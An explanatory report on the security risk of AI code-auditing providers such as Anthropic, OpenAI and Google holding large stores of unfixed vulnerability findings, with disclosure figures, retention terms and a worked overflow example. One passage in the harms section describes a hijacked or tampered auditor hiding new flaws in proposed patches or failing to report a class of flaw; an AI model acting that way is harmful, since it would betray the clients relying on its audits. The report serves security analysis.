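# The Risk of One AI Provider Knowing Everyone's Software Flaws

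## What an AI code auditor does and what it learns

An AI code auditor is an AI model, together with the software around it, that reads a program's source code to find security flaws. These flaws are mistakes that let someone make a program do what its owner did not intend. On CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

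The company that runs an AI auditor (the provider) usually runs it for many clients at once. A client here is any organisation or project whose code the auditor reads, whether or not it asked for the audit. The provider can therefore know about unfixed flaws in a bank's software, a web browser and an operating system at the same time. Holding all this knowledge in one place creates a risk separate from the better-known one that criminals will use AI to find flaws themselves.

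### From a flaw to an installed fix

Suppose that banks and online shops read payment messages with the same open-source library, which is shared code that anyone may read and build into their own programs. The library sets aside 32 bytes of memory for the payer's name and rejects any name longer than 32 characters. But some characters take up more than one byte. In the usual encoding, a plain letter takes up one byte and é takes up two, so a name made of 32 é's passes the check, fills 64 bytes and overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. In this library, that is the value that records whether the sender is an administrator, where zero means no and anything else means yes.

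Until the people who maintain the library's code learn of the mistake, it is a zero-day, a flaw with no fix because the software's maker does not know of it or has only just learned of it. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a flaw to attack a system. Here the exploit would be a few lines of code that send one message with a strange name.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's auditor would find such a flaw. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet, as the payment library does, gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different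 file, with an instruction that amounts to "please find a security vulnerability". Each copy reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. If it thinks it has found a flaw, it writes a bug report with a demonstration exploit and steps to reproduce the problem. Another copy then judges whether the reported flaw is real and worth attention.

Real flaws can be just as small. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service uses. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Ordinary video never has that many slices, but an attacker can build a frame that does. FFmpeg then treats empty space as part of the picture and writes outside its memory.

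The auditor produces findings, each of which describes one suspected or confirmed flaw, its location and how someone could attack it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what the company records for each finding from its own scans of open-source software, including the project, the exact version of the code, the flaw's location, the technical details, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a digital fingerprint of the demonstration exploit. A maintainer needs nearly all of this information to write a fix, and an attacker could use it too.

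The next step is triage, which means checking whether a finding is real and how serious it is. Anthropic passes findings to six outside security firms, which reproduce the flaw, rate it and write a report for the maintainer. For the payment library, someone at one of these firms would send the message with 32 é's to a test copy and see whether it made them an administrator. In an early sample of 198 reports, the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time, so even a finding no person has checked is useful to a thief.

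The firm or the provider then tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline. This is called coordinated disclosure. Carlini and colleagues give Anthropic's deadline as at most 135 days (90 plus 45) after the report. In the meantime, the company publishes a hash commitment, a digital fingerprint that can later prove what the finding contained without revealing it now. The maintainers correct the check so that it counts bytes, and release the fix as a patch. They may also obtain a CVE record, an entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, but some maintainers release a fix without any public notice.

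After a fix is released, every bank and shop that uses the software still has to install it. On the public dashboard for its open-source findings, Anthropic (2026) counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and warns that this does not guarantee wide installation. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong, so the release makes things worse for a bank that never updates. Carlini and colleagues report that their model could turn flaws that were known but not yet widely patched into exploits.

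### Glasswing and the competing services

Anthropic drew wide attention to this kind of auditing on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations also received access. By then the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

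In June the company invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it folded Glasswing into a larger scheme with three levels of access, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing's members move to the least restricted level. Two days later Anthropic (2026) announced a programme that also sends its engineers on site to the defenders of critical infrastructure.

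OpenAI's counterpart is Codex Security, which started in October 2025 as Aardvark (OpenAI, *Introducing Aardvark*). According to The Hacker News (2026), it drafts a threat model of a client's code (an account of who might attack it and how), tests suspected flaws in isolation and proposes fixes, and OpenAI has since made it part of a wider programme called Daybreak. In November 2026 OpenAI added a specialised model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a tool for finding and validating exploitable flaws.

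Google's Big Sleep agent searches for flaws, and CodeMender, which Google announced in October 2025, writes patches. Microsoft used its Security Copilot assistant in 2025 to find flaws in open-source bootloaders, the programs that start a computer. Both companies are also Glasswing partners and offer Anthropic's model to Glasswing participants through their own clouds, so the companies in this field are less independent of one another than their separate products suggest.

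### Three routes to the knowledge

A provider learns the most when it scans open-source code on its own initiative. Anthropic chooses the project, runs the model, stores the finding with its demonstration exploit, picks the firm that triages it and tracks the maintainers' response. By 2 November 2026 it had reported flaws to 680 projects. The published findings include flaws in the Linux kernel, the OpenSSL encryption library, the PostgreSQL database, LibreOffice and many others. None of these projects had to sign up first, and for a period Anthropic and its contractors may be the only ones who know about a given flaw. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a service that maintainers can join to receive the model's reports without waiting for human review.

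Private code reaches the provider when a client uses a hosted scanner. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes one such product for business customers. The client gives the scanner access to its code repositories by installing an app or providing a token, which works like a password. The model reads everything in scope, writes a threat model and then keeps checking as programmers change the code. The client can also add details the code alone would not reveal: how it deploys the software, who can reach the software and which risks it has decided to accept.

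The last item, accepted risks, covers weaknesses that the client knows about and has chosen to live with, so they may stay open for years. Each finding also has a field describing how an attacker would reach and exploit the problem. The provider's systems therefore handle the private code, a guide to its surroundings and a ranked list of ways to attack it. The product does not offer zero data retention, a setting under which the provider stores nothing after processing, but this does not mean that Anthropic's staff read any of the material.

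A private scan can also reveal flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's terms forbid clients to scan outside projects, except for open-source code in their own codebase. If a bank scanned its payment system, the auditor could find the é flaw in the shared library, and the provider's systems would then contain a way into every shop that uses that library.

It is much less certain what a provider learns when partners run the model on their own systems, as Glasswing's members do. Each partner decides what to scan and what to do with the results. It can reach the model directly through Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its questions and the model's answers must pass through somebody's servers, but the partner does not have to report its findings to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the flaws companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find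 and quietly fix in their own software never appear on Anthropic's dashboard.

The best clue comes from Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, while Anthropic's own open-source scanning found 5,500 between April and October. Anthropic got the partners' figure by surveying a limited number of them, and it expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. It probably wouldn't have needed a survey if it had a complete list of its partners' findings. The provider therefore probably has its poorest records, at least in organised form, for the largest group of flaws. The raw exchanges may still be stored on a server, depending on retention terms.

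### The concern as first stated

The journalist Kelsey Piper described the problem on the day Glasswing began, writing that a private company now had "incredibly powerful zero-day exploits of almost every software project you've heard of." Platformer quoted the remark in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a column whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

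Taken literally, Piper's remark went somewhat beyond the evidence. Anthropic had reported a great many flaws, but an attacker still has to turn a flaw into an exploit. Carlini and colleagues thought this would be hard to do with the FFmpeg flaw. Their model also failed to build a functional exploit for a flaw it had found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's system apart from another's. Still, Anthropic's models were quickly getting better at turning flaws into exploits. Working from flaws that Firefox had already patched, Anthropic's previous model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A company that holds both the findings and the model could make much of Piper's overstatement true.

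Platformer distinguished two effects. Power was centralised, as Piper's remark illustrates, and so was risk, because thieves now had more reason to target a single company. The column's example of what they might want was the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who stole the weights would still have to run the searches, which takes a lot of computing power. Stolen findings would provide the results immediately, though they lose value as clients install fixes.

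The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, compared Glasswing with bug bounties, the schemes through which companies have long paid outside researchers to report flaws. In a bug bounty, a researcher discovers the flaw, a separate platform triages it and the software's maker writes the patch. Under Glasswing, one organisation discovered flaws, coordinated their disclosure and decided who could use the model. The group saw a case for this arrangement, because checking that a patch works takes people who know the code well, and Glasswing brought them together. But it expected restricting access to a closed group to become untenable once other models caught up. Anthropic itself suggested at the launch that an independent body might be the best home for such work in the medium term.

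The six firms that now do triage for Anthropic check its judgement, but dividing the roles this way also means that descriptions of unfixed flaws may be held in six more places.

OpenAI has argued that advanced defensive abilities should not be concentrated among a few organizations, and it wants defenders everywhere to have access to the models. Wider access would help more defenders find flaws, but if they all used one company's hosted scanner, knowledge of those flaws would stay largely with that company, because each new client would add its code and findings to the same systems.

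### Four ways to harm

The most obvious danger is that someone steals the findings. An intruder or dishonest employee who copied the record of the é flaw would know which file and line contain it and what message to send to exploit it, and could attack every bank and shop that had not installed the fix.

An attacker might instead ignore the findings and hijack the auditor's access. A hosted scanner can read its clients' private repositories and prepare changes to their code. Whoever controlled it could copy that code or hide a new flaw in a proposed fix, much as the 2020 SolarWinds attackers reached their victims through a trusted supplier's update. Anthropic promises that no change from *Claude Security* ships without the client's approval, but this protects clients only as far as their reviewers can recognise a bad patch.

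An AI auditor can also cause harm without an intruder, simply by being wrong. The Internet Governance Project cites tests in which about 20% of the patches written by even the best AI system passed every automated check but were still incorrect. One common error was to treat the symptom instead of the cause. For example, an auditor might try to fix the payment library by enlarging the memory for the name from 32 bytes to 64. The é's would then fit, but many emoji take up four bytes each, so a name of 32 emoji would need 128 bytes. Someone who tampered with the model could make it leave such mistakes in its patches or fail to report one type of flaw.

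Finally, the lawful holder can use the knowledge as leverage. A provider, or a government with authority over it, could warn some clients before others or withhold a finding for its own use. Encryption and guarded servers would not prevent this, because the lawful holder has the keys. Deleting findings promptly would limit both theft and leverage, but it would not stop an attacker who had taken over the scanner or correct a bad patch.

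## How unfixed findings accumulate

A provider's collection of unfixed findings and their supporting evidence grows when the auditor discovers a flaw, and shrinks when someone fixes a flaw or shows that a finding was never real. If an auditor finds ten flaws a day and maintainers fix one, the collection grows by nine a day. Anthropic publishes enough about its scans of open-source software to calculate this growth with real figures.

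### Who knows about a flaw at each stage

In the earlier payment library example, a name made of 32 é's turns the sender into an administrator. When the model first writes up this flaw, the finding is a candidate, which Anthropic defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that has not yet been triaged. At that point only the provider has the finding, and possibly none of its staff have read it.

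Next, one of the six outside firms reproduces the attack, so it also knows about the flaw. The maintainers may still have to wait to be told, since Anthropic acknowledges that it and the firms have confirmed many flaws they lack the capacity to report. A thief would want these findings most, because an expert has confirmed they are real and the people who could fix them don't know about them.

The maintainers learn of the flaw when the report arrives. If they reply, Anthropic counts the finding as acknowledged. When they later release a fix, attackers can compare it with the old code. Silvanovich (2026), explaining the reasoning of Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that AI has made this comparison so fast that defenders should assume attackers can turn a patch into an exploit almost immediately. Silvanovich calls the time between a fix's release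 and its installation the patch gap.

Anthropic's dashboard gives these totals. They are cumulative, so a patched flaw is also among the candidates.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Who knows of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 23,019 | 37,966 | The provider |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | The provider and a triage firm |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | The provider and a triage firm |
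| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | The provider, the maintainers and sometimes a triage firm |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 | The same people |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | Anyone who compares the two versions |
| Installed | No count | No count | Anyone who compares the two versions |

Some findings skip outside review. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight from Anthropic to the maintainers.

### Growth from May to November

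On 22 May Anthropic had 23,019 candidate flaws and had reported 1,596 of them to maintainers, leaving 21,423 unreported. By 2 November the number of unreported candidates had risen to 32,879, and the number of flaws that maintainers knew about but had not patched had risen from 1,499 to 4,458. Over these 164 days the models produced about 91 candidates a day, while maintainers released about three patches a day.

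Most of the growth came after early September. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by the security researcher Garrity (2026), recorded 26,153 candidates at that point. The total had risen by about 3,100 over the summer, and it rose by almost 12,000 in the next two months.

Meanwhile, human review slowed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the outside firms had reviewed 5,008 findings by 26 August. That works out at about 32 a day since May. From late August to November, they reviewed about 20 a day. At that pace, they would need about four years to review the candidates that nobody has yet reviewed or reported, even if the models found nothing more.

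Maintainers are struggling too. They had replied to 91% of reports in May but only 71% in November. Anthropic wrote in its May update that some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. The share of reports that led to a patch did double, from 6% to 12%, though many of the reports were only weeks old in May.

A collection of unfixed findings doesn't have to grow like this. Cornelißen's much smaller AI search of open-source code has produced 120 findings in 15 projects. All 120 have gone to the maintainers, who have fixed 80% of them, leaving about 24 open. A large provider could also search only as fast as it can report what it finds. But the flaws it didn't look for would still be in the software, and an attacker with a similar model might find them.

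### What the totals overstate and omit

The figure of 32,879 unreported candidates overstates the number of secret, working flaws. It includes 367 findings that outside firms reviewed and rejected, and an unknown number of false alarms among the unreviewed findings. The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, but Anthropic prioritises findings that look critical or high in severity, so the confirmation rate for the rest could be much lower.

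Many findings are also duplicates. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report, each listed by its digital fingerprint. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries are duplicates and 419 are withdrawn. In November Anthropic stopped counting the duplicates as reported, and three of its totals fell below their October levels. This probably explains why the number of reports sent without outside review fell from almost 5,000 in October to 3,225 in November. Anthropic doesn't mention removing the duplicates from the candidate total. If it left them there, the subtraction counts them as unreported even though maintainers have already received them.

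The count also widened from Claude Mythos Preview alone in the May totals to all Claude models in the November totals, which may explain part of the apparent growth. Between 26 August and 2 November, the number of reviewed findings rose by 1,368, but the number of confirmed findings rose by 1,433. The firms can't have confirmed more new findings than they reviewed, so Anthropic must have revised some older verdicts or changed what it counts.

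Two small samples give a rough idea of how many of the unreported candidates are real. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional testers checked 97 findings that the model had rated critical or high. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates and one invalid. If the same share of the 32,879 candidates were fit to report, that would be about 29,000 flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, accepted only six of the first 25 reports they assessed from a recent batch, and at that rate the number would be about 8,000. Neither sample is representative, since the testers saw only the findings rated most serious and curl is a single, heavily examined project, but even 8,000 flaws would be a very large collection.

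Many of these flaws are probably less dangerous than the model's ratings suggest. Garrity compared the published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers know which parts of their code an attacker can reach, so their ratings are probably more accurate, although they may have reasons to play down flaws in their own work.

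The totals also leave out everything found in private code. By 22 May, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws in their own software. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 flaws of all severities. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met in mid-May as the company raced to fix the flaws the model had found in its code.

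Flaws found in a company's own code may not stay unfixed as long as those in open-source code, because the company can fix them without persuading a volunteer. Customers of Anthropic's hosted scanner used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### The disclosure deadline

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Until now it has given maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will give them 30 days if the flaw is of critical or high severity and 45 days otherwise. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the deadlines are shorter because AI has made it more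 likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the full rules. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. If maintainers don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

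Google is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that Project Zero will allow 60 days starting in February 2027 and 30 days starting in January 2028.

These deadlines limit how long a reported flaw can stay secret. If the maintainers of the payment library do nothing for 30 days, Anthropic publishes the flaw. Its copy of the finding is then hardly worth stealing, but every bank that uses the library is still exposed.

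But Anthropic's deadline runs only from the day it notifies the maintainers, which it promises to do "as soon as possible". Suppose the model finds the é flaw on 1 February 2027 and the finding waits 300 days for someone to review it. Anthropic reports it on 28 November, so the deadline falls on 28 December. By then Anthropic would have held the flaw for 330 days and still kept to its 30-day limit. In its May update, the company said the industry's convention is to disclose a flaw 90 days after it is discovered. If Anthropic had counted from discovery, all 21,423 candidates unreported in May would have been due for disclosure by 20 August.

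The new policy could even lengthen the queue. Anthropic promises to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many. Maintainers who have 30 days per flaw instead of 90 can responsibly accept fewer at a time. Anthropic would then hold the remaining flaws, with no deadline for reporting them.

Anthropic has not always published on time either. In June VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted ten undisclosed findings already past the 90-day window and 168 more that would soon reach it. According to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new policy, maintainers get 30 extra days for critical- and high-severity flaws still unpublished after the old deadline. On 1 January, Anthropic will start publishing the ones that remain unfixed.

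### Reports without human review

Anthropic's other response to the backlog is OSS Scanner, which sends maintainers the model's reports unreviewed. When Anthropic launched it on 8 October, the company had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Two days later, nine projects had joined, including Bitcoin Core and the Homebrew package manager.

For these projects, the service shortens the time during which only the provider knows about a flaw. It also moves triage to the maintainers, which can go well. The makers of the wolfSSL encryption library found 72 of their 74 reports valid. But Anthropic built the service for projects that can already keep up with its verified reports, so a library that two people maintain in their evenings will probably stay in the slower queue.

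An unreviewed report also has no deadline. The countdown starts only if Anthropic later confirms the finding and tells the maintainers. Anthropic's terms require the maintainers to keep the report confidential until they fix the flaw. A real flaw in a pile of unread reports could therefore stay secret indefinitely, with one copy of the report in the maintainers' inbox and another on Anthropic's servers.

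Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be made in public, because so many were coming in. Attackers can read these reports as easily as maintainers can, without having to steal them.

### VulnCheck's criticism

In November Garrity argued that the whole effort had produced little. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. Garrity could attribute 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far in 2026. Attackers had used only two of those flaws. One, in the publishing platform Ghost, let anyone read the database without logging in.

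Garrity also doubted the 94.2% confirmation rate because of the many duplicate findings and curl's assessment of the reports it received. Of 34 reports that curl had published, its maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and had not yet assessed nine.

Cornelißen checked these claims against the dashboard and found that the numbers were right but VulnCheck had misread some of them. VulnCheck describes all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", although most show little more than a fingerprint, a date and a severity rating. The 94.2% figure covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total, and Anthropic's definition counts a duplicate of a real flaw as real. Cornelißen accepts that the burden on maintainers is heavy, and notes that VulnCheck sells flaw data and ends its article by advertising its own products.

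The two sides also disagree about how many flaws maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck uses the 217 that the ledger marks as fixed, while the dashboard lists 629 flaws with a released patch. Cornelißen treats the 217 as part of the 629, which means the ledger still lists about 412 patched flaws as disclosed, not fixed.

The most likely reason is that the ledger's label changes only when Anthropic reveals a finding's details, which under the current policy happens about 45 days after a patch. This delay can't be the whole explanation, because in early September the dashboard already showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger listed 202 as fixed. The waiting period for all 421 should have ended by late October, yet the ledger's count rose by only 15. Anthropic has either held back many details for longer than usual or failed to update the labels.

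The better number for measuring the collection is 629, because it counts released patches. It may be too low, since Anthropic has to search for patches that maintainers release without announcing them. By this count, maintainers patched 208 more flaws between September and November, which is many more than 15 but very few compared with almost 12,000 new candidates.

VulnCheck's criticism matters for judging how useful the collection would be to a thief. The collection is worth less than its size implies if many findings are false or trivial, as curl's experience suggests. But the real flaws in it stay useful for longer if fixes are as slow as Garrity believes.

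### How concentrated AI auditing is

The worry about one provider knowing everyone's flaws depends on a single company doing much of the finding. Anthropic's share of this year's CVE records is only 0.5%, but that is partly because it has reported so few of its candidates, and CVE records mostly describe flaws that are already public. If 8,000 to 29,000 of the unreported candidates are real, they equal 8% to 31% of all CVE records published this year. The comparison is rough, since many flaws never get a record.

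Anthropic also has serious competitors. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code* mentions internal AI agents at Amazon and Microsoft that find and repair flaws. OpenAI sells its own auditor and reports flaws in other people's software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* describes a restricted internal mailing list for handling them. It is unclear how many unfixed findings each of these companies holds. The Glasswing partners' 129,000 or more flaws, the largest known group found by AI, are spread across the partners themselves.

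No single company therefore controls AI auditing, but different auditors may rely on the same model. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) describes how Anthropic's new programme combines Claude with the expertise of established cybersecurity companies. A bank that hired two such companies for independent opinions might be sending its code to Claude twice.

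Competition would weaken any one provider's leverage, because a client could hear about a flaw from another provider if the first withheld it. It would do less to prevent theft of the findings. If three providers each found the é flaw, at least one would probably report it sooner than a single provider would, but until the banks installed the fix, a thief could steal it from any of the three.

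## What is kept, who holds copies and for how long

For example, a bank that uses the flawed payment library might scan its private payment system with *Claude Security*, Anthropic's hosted scanner. The scanner finds the é flaw, and the bank installs the fix a week later. By then the scan has produced many other records, and marking the flaw as fixed doesn't remove them.

### The records of one scan

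The bank first gives the scanner access to its code through an app or a token. If the bank's code server is behind a firewall, Anthropic also requires the bank to let in traffic from the scanner's addresses. This access continues after the first scan because the service keeps checking new code.

The model then reads the code. Anthropic notes that the model can also read the Git history, which stores every earlier version, including any passwords that programmers typed into a file and later deleted. One project can include up to eight repositories, some of which the model may read only as background, without reporting flaws in them. The bank can also upload architecture documents.

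The model drafts a threat model from this material, and the bank can edit it. According to OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, a useful threat model lists where outside data enters the system, the assumptions about whom the system trusts, how sensitive data moves through it, and which areas the team wants checked first. The bank's version might record that payment messages come only from partner banks, that the message server can write to the ledger, and that an old settlement server will get no updates before it is replaced in 2028.

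The finding contains the location of the é flaw, a way to attack it, the conditions the attack needs to succeed and a fix for the code, sometimes with a diagram of the attacker's route. It also lists the employee assigned to the problem and every change to the record. A finding in OpenAI's scanner includes excerpts of the code and the output of the validation test, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security setup*.

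Staff can dismiss a finding as a false positive, a duplicate or an accepted risk, and add a note. If a later scan reports the same problem, the scanner matches it to the dismissed finding and keeps it closed. This matching requires Anthropic to keep a record of the dismissed finding.

When the bank asks for a patch, the service opens a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that session creates its own transcript. The table lists these records with the retention periods that Anthropic gives on its support pages, in *Covered Models* and in *API and data retention*.

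| Record | Contents | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| App permission or token | The ability to read the code | No period stated, but the client can revoke it |
| Code and documents | Current code, earlier versions, architecture notes | No period stated |
| Threat model | Deployment, access, accepted risks | No period stated |
| Open and fixed findings | Location, evidence, attack path, suggested fix | No period stated |
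| Dismissed findings | The same details and the reason for dismissal | No period stated |
| Model inputs and outputs | Code and the model's analysis of it | At least 30 days |
| Patch session on a programmer's computer | Transcript | Six years by default, if Anthropic's compliance service captures it |
| Patch session in the cloud | Transcript | No period stated |
| Activity log | A record of the company's use of Claude | Six years |

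It is unclear whether the scanner keeps a full copy of the repository between scans or fetches it again each time. Anthropic also keeps material beyond the 30 days if it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires it. Security work may be unusually likely to prompt such an investigation. Anthropic warns that the cybersecurity filters on its Fable models flag some requests during code scans, but doesn't say whether such a flag extends retention.

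### Why accepted risks and threat models are valuable

The é flaw is of no use against this bank once it installs the fix. A weakness that the bank has accepted in its old settlement server stays useful to a thief until 2028, and the bank's own staff have confirmed that it is real. If they accepted it because only machines inside the bank's network can reach the server, a thief who reads their note learns to break into one of those machines first.

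A threat model helps an attacker exploit even flaws that nobody has found yet. The attacker has to work out which machines accept data from outside and which of them can move money. The bank's threat model shows both, and most of it stays true when the code changes. It also makes small flaws easier to combine, because it shows what each machine can reach. A minor mistake in the message server matters much more if that server can write to the ledger.

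Some findings are dangerous because they were dismissed by mistake. If an engineer takes the é flaw for a false positive, the scanner will keep it closed in later scans. A thief who checked the dismissed findings more carefully could then find a working attack that the bank had stopped looking for.

However, companies often accept risks because they are hard to exploit or would do little damage. To a thief, one open flaw that lets a stranger take over a server could be worth more than a hundred accepted risks. A thief who had the code could also ask an AI model to draft most of the threat model, as the scanner did. The hard part would be reconstructing what the bank's staff added because the code doesn't show it.

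### Claude Security's terms

*Claude Security* offers neither zero data retention nor customer-managed keys. A customer-managed key sits in the customer's own cloud account and encrypts what the provider stores. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour of the customer disabling the key. This would let a customer quickly block access to its findings after a break-in at the provider. But a company that turns on such a key for its other work with Claude loses access to *Claude Security*.

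*Claude Security* requires the Claude Enterprise plan, under which Anthropic keeps data indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit of at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, these limits apply to chats, projects and artifacts (the documents and small programs that Claude creates), but not to features that run Claude Code in the cloud. That document doesn't mention *Claude Security*, so a bank that chose 30 days couldn't be sure that its findings would be deleted on time.

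The number of copies grew in November 2026, when Anthropic copied the findings from most projects in the scanner's earlier version into new projects and archived the originals. It did not copy some projects, including those that clients had already archived. Anthropic then retired the earlier version on the 23rd. Clients can no longer open that version or export anything from it, and Anthropic doesn't give a date for deleting its contents.

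The new copies lack the date the scanner first found each flaw and the name of the person who dismissed it. Without the date, a bank investigating a theft would find it harder to work out how long a flaw had been open. The move also lets staff with permission to view all projects see some findings that used to be private, even when they have no access to the code on GitHub.

For customers who need zero retention, Anthropic offers a separate *Claude Security* plugin that saves its reports and patches to a folder on the customer's own computer. The plugin still has to send the code to a model, but customers can use a zero-retention contract or a model that another cloud company hosts. Only the hosted scanner runs on Mythos, Anthropic's most capable family of models for this work, so customers who choose the plugin to keep the findings themselves give up the stronger model.

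Anthropic has begun to relax this trade-off elsewhere, but not for the hosted scanner. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company introduced 30-day retention for its strongest models in June, which led Microsoft and others to restrict their internal use. In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data used to detect misuse in the customer's own cloud account. Until that system reaches them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with tighter limits on security work.

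### OpenAI, Google and GitHub

Google gives the most precise terms. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* describes a program on the client's computer that sends only selected files and excerpts, so Google doesn't receive the full repository. Google keeps session data, including code excerpts, for up to seven days so that an interrupted scan can resume, and the client can delete it sooner. Findings and patches accumulate in memory during the scan, and Google doesn't save them in a long-lived database. Google also promises that its engineers can't read customer data in the live system.

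Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* lists "zero retention of source code data" among the product's features. That is hard to reconcile with keeping excerpts for a week, so a buyer should rely on Google's documentation.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's hosted scanner makes a temporary copy of the whole repository in an isolated container, where the analysis can last several days. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* reported that the service had analysed more than 30,000 codebases. OpenAI's help page, *Codex Security*, covers scans, patches and access roles but gives no retention period for findings.

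Clients must therefore rely on OpenAI's general terms for businesses. OpenAI lets customers on its Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu plans control how long it keeps their data. Codex Security is also available on the Business and Pro plans, which aren't listed as having this control. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* adds that the company encrypts stored data and offers zero retention to qualifying organisations. Only Enterprise and Edu customers with a named account representative can hold their own encryption keys. The scanner's help page doesn't mention zero retention or customer-held keys. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* describes an alternative, a plugin that stores findings on the client's machine.

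GitHub is in a different position because it already stores its customers' code. Its Copilot Autofix tool drafts fixes for alerts from CodeQL, GitHub's code analysis engine. *About autofix for code scanning* explains that the tool uses an OpenAI model and is on by default wherever CodeQL runs, so a company may be using it without having decided to. According to *What is an Application Card?*, the model receives the alert, the code around the flaw and roughly the first ten lines of each file involved. GitHub then stores the suggested fix with the alert, but does not state for how long. In July 2026 it also began a public preview of AI that looks for flaws itself, announced in *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026).

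| | Claude Security | Codex Security, hosted | CodeMender | Copilot Autofix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code used | Whole repositories | Temporary copy of the repository | Selected files and excerpts | Excerpts from code GitHub already hosts |
| Where findings are | The client's project at Anthropic | The client's workspace at OpenAI | In memory during the scan | GitHub's code-scanning system |
| Retention of findings | No period stated | No period stated | Not in long-lived storage; session data up to 7 days | No period stated |
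| Customer-held keys | No | Not stated for this product | Not stated | Not stated |
| Training on customer code | Only with permission | Not by default for businesses | No | No |

### Copies outside the provider

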